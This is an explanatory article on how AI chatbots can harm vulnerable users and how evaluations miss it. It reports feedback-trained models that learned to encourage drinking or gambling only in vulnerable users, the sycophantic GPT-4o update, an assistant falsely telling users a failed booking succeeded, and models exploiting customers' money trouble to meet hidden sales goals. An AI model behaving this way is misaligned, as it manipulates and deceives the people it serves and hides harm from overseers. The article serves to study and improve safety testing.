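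In one set of conversations, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or violent impulses. Vulnerable users had traits suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rated replies highly when these encouraged the behaviour. Other users preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

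To see why such training favours this behaviour, suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 4 and honest advice 9.

| How the model behaves | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8.9 |
| Encourages everyone | 4.1 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 9.0 |

Targeting the vulnerable users gives the highest average rating, so a developer who watched the average would see a small improvement of 0.1 points. Reading 100 random conversations might not reveal the problem either, because there is a 13% chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user.

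Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful replies. Training with 2% vulnerable users barely changed the model's scores on public benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Those benchmarks rarely contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it had a side effect in a test where the assistant tried to book tickets and the booking system failed. Without the filter, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, but with it the assistant learned to talk them out of booking, which is harder to notice.

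All the users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The results therefore show what feedback training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues point to a separate study with real people, in which training on evaluators' approval led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, though not the targeting of a vulnerable minority.

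### The update that most testers liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI said this could raise concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour.

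The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

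Training on user feedback probably contributed. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The case differs from the 2024 experiment in that OpenAI described a general change in behaviour and didn't report that the model singled out vulnerable people. In both cases, though, a test that averages everyone's approval can miss harm to a few users, because most people may enjoy a little flattery, while someone in a crisis can come to harm when a chatbot validates a dangerous plan.

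Even a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users and acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. If one in 10,000 of them was at serious risk from sycophantic replies, that would have been 50,000 people.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. In effect, this would set a minimum standard that good average results can't offset.

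### Hidden sales goals and disclosed weaknesses

A model can also exploit vulnerable users without feedback training, because the company that deploys it can give it a goal that works against their interests. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions. In one decision, an airline customer can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher.

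The researchers first asked each model what it would recommend and kept only decisions where it clearly preferred one option. They then instructed the model to promote the other option. The customer's message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as one saying that money was extremely tight or one saying that it was not an issue. Two language-model judges recorded whether the reply used this information to push the company's option.

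This design separates targeting from ordinary selling. Suppose the sales goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 2% to 20% when money is tight, and from 1% to 8% when it isn't. The targeting effect is the difference between the two increases, 18 − 7 = 11 percentage points.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. For the nine models with downloadable weights, the average targeting effects were:

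| What the customer disclosed | Targeting effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Money trouble | +10.4 |
| Anxiety | +6.7 |
| Nobody to talk to | No effect |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 |

Averaged over all four disclosures, the effect would be only about 3 points, less than a third of the effect for people with money trouble. Models also differed widely. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies under any of the instructions, so this behavior is avoidable in current models.

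The customers were simulated, but Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which real people got advice from assistants with hidden goals. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the assistants as helpful. As in the customer-service study, the problem could not be detected from the ratings.

### Simulated users in crisis

Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal or delusional people to an untested chatbot, so most tests of these situations use simulated users. Several teams published such tests in 2026.

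In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a language model plays teenagers with mental health problems in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with a chatbot. Clinicians wrote and reviewed the opening scenarios and helped develop the safety criteria in 11 rounds of discussion. They also judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic, without knowing which model had produced each conversation. The simulated teenager responds to what the chatbot has just written, which a fixed script couldn't do, so the evaluation can test what happens when a chatbot refuses a request and the teenager pushes back.

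*Lost in Delusion* (2026) varies the user's state more systematically. It follows 30 simulated people through 16-turn conversations, with three patterns of distress, and compares conversations with and without delusions. Like the paired messages about money, this comparison can separate the effect of one vulnerability from everything else about the person.

It is still unclear how well any of this predicts results with real people. *SimAI* (2026) simulated long conversations between 42 vulnerable users and three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such users. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods imitate real users, and both could be wrong. *SimAI* recommends further comparisons with expert role-play and, where it is ethical, with records of real conversations. Seshadri and colleagues' results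 also suggest caution, because even healthy adults dealing with a shopping problem behaved differently from their simulated counterparts.

How scores are summarised matters within a single conversation too. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulates people at risk of suicide in 20-turn conversations with companion chatbots. For each turn, a language-model judge records how serious the user's risk is, whether the chatbot recognised it, and whether the reply was protective or harmful. A chatbot that responds well 19 times and then misses a suicide plan averages 95% across turns. Counting the conversations with at least one serious failure would reveal the problem, as would reporting that count separately for the users at greatest risk.
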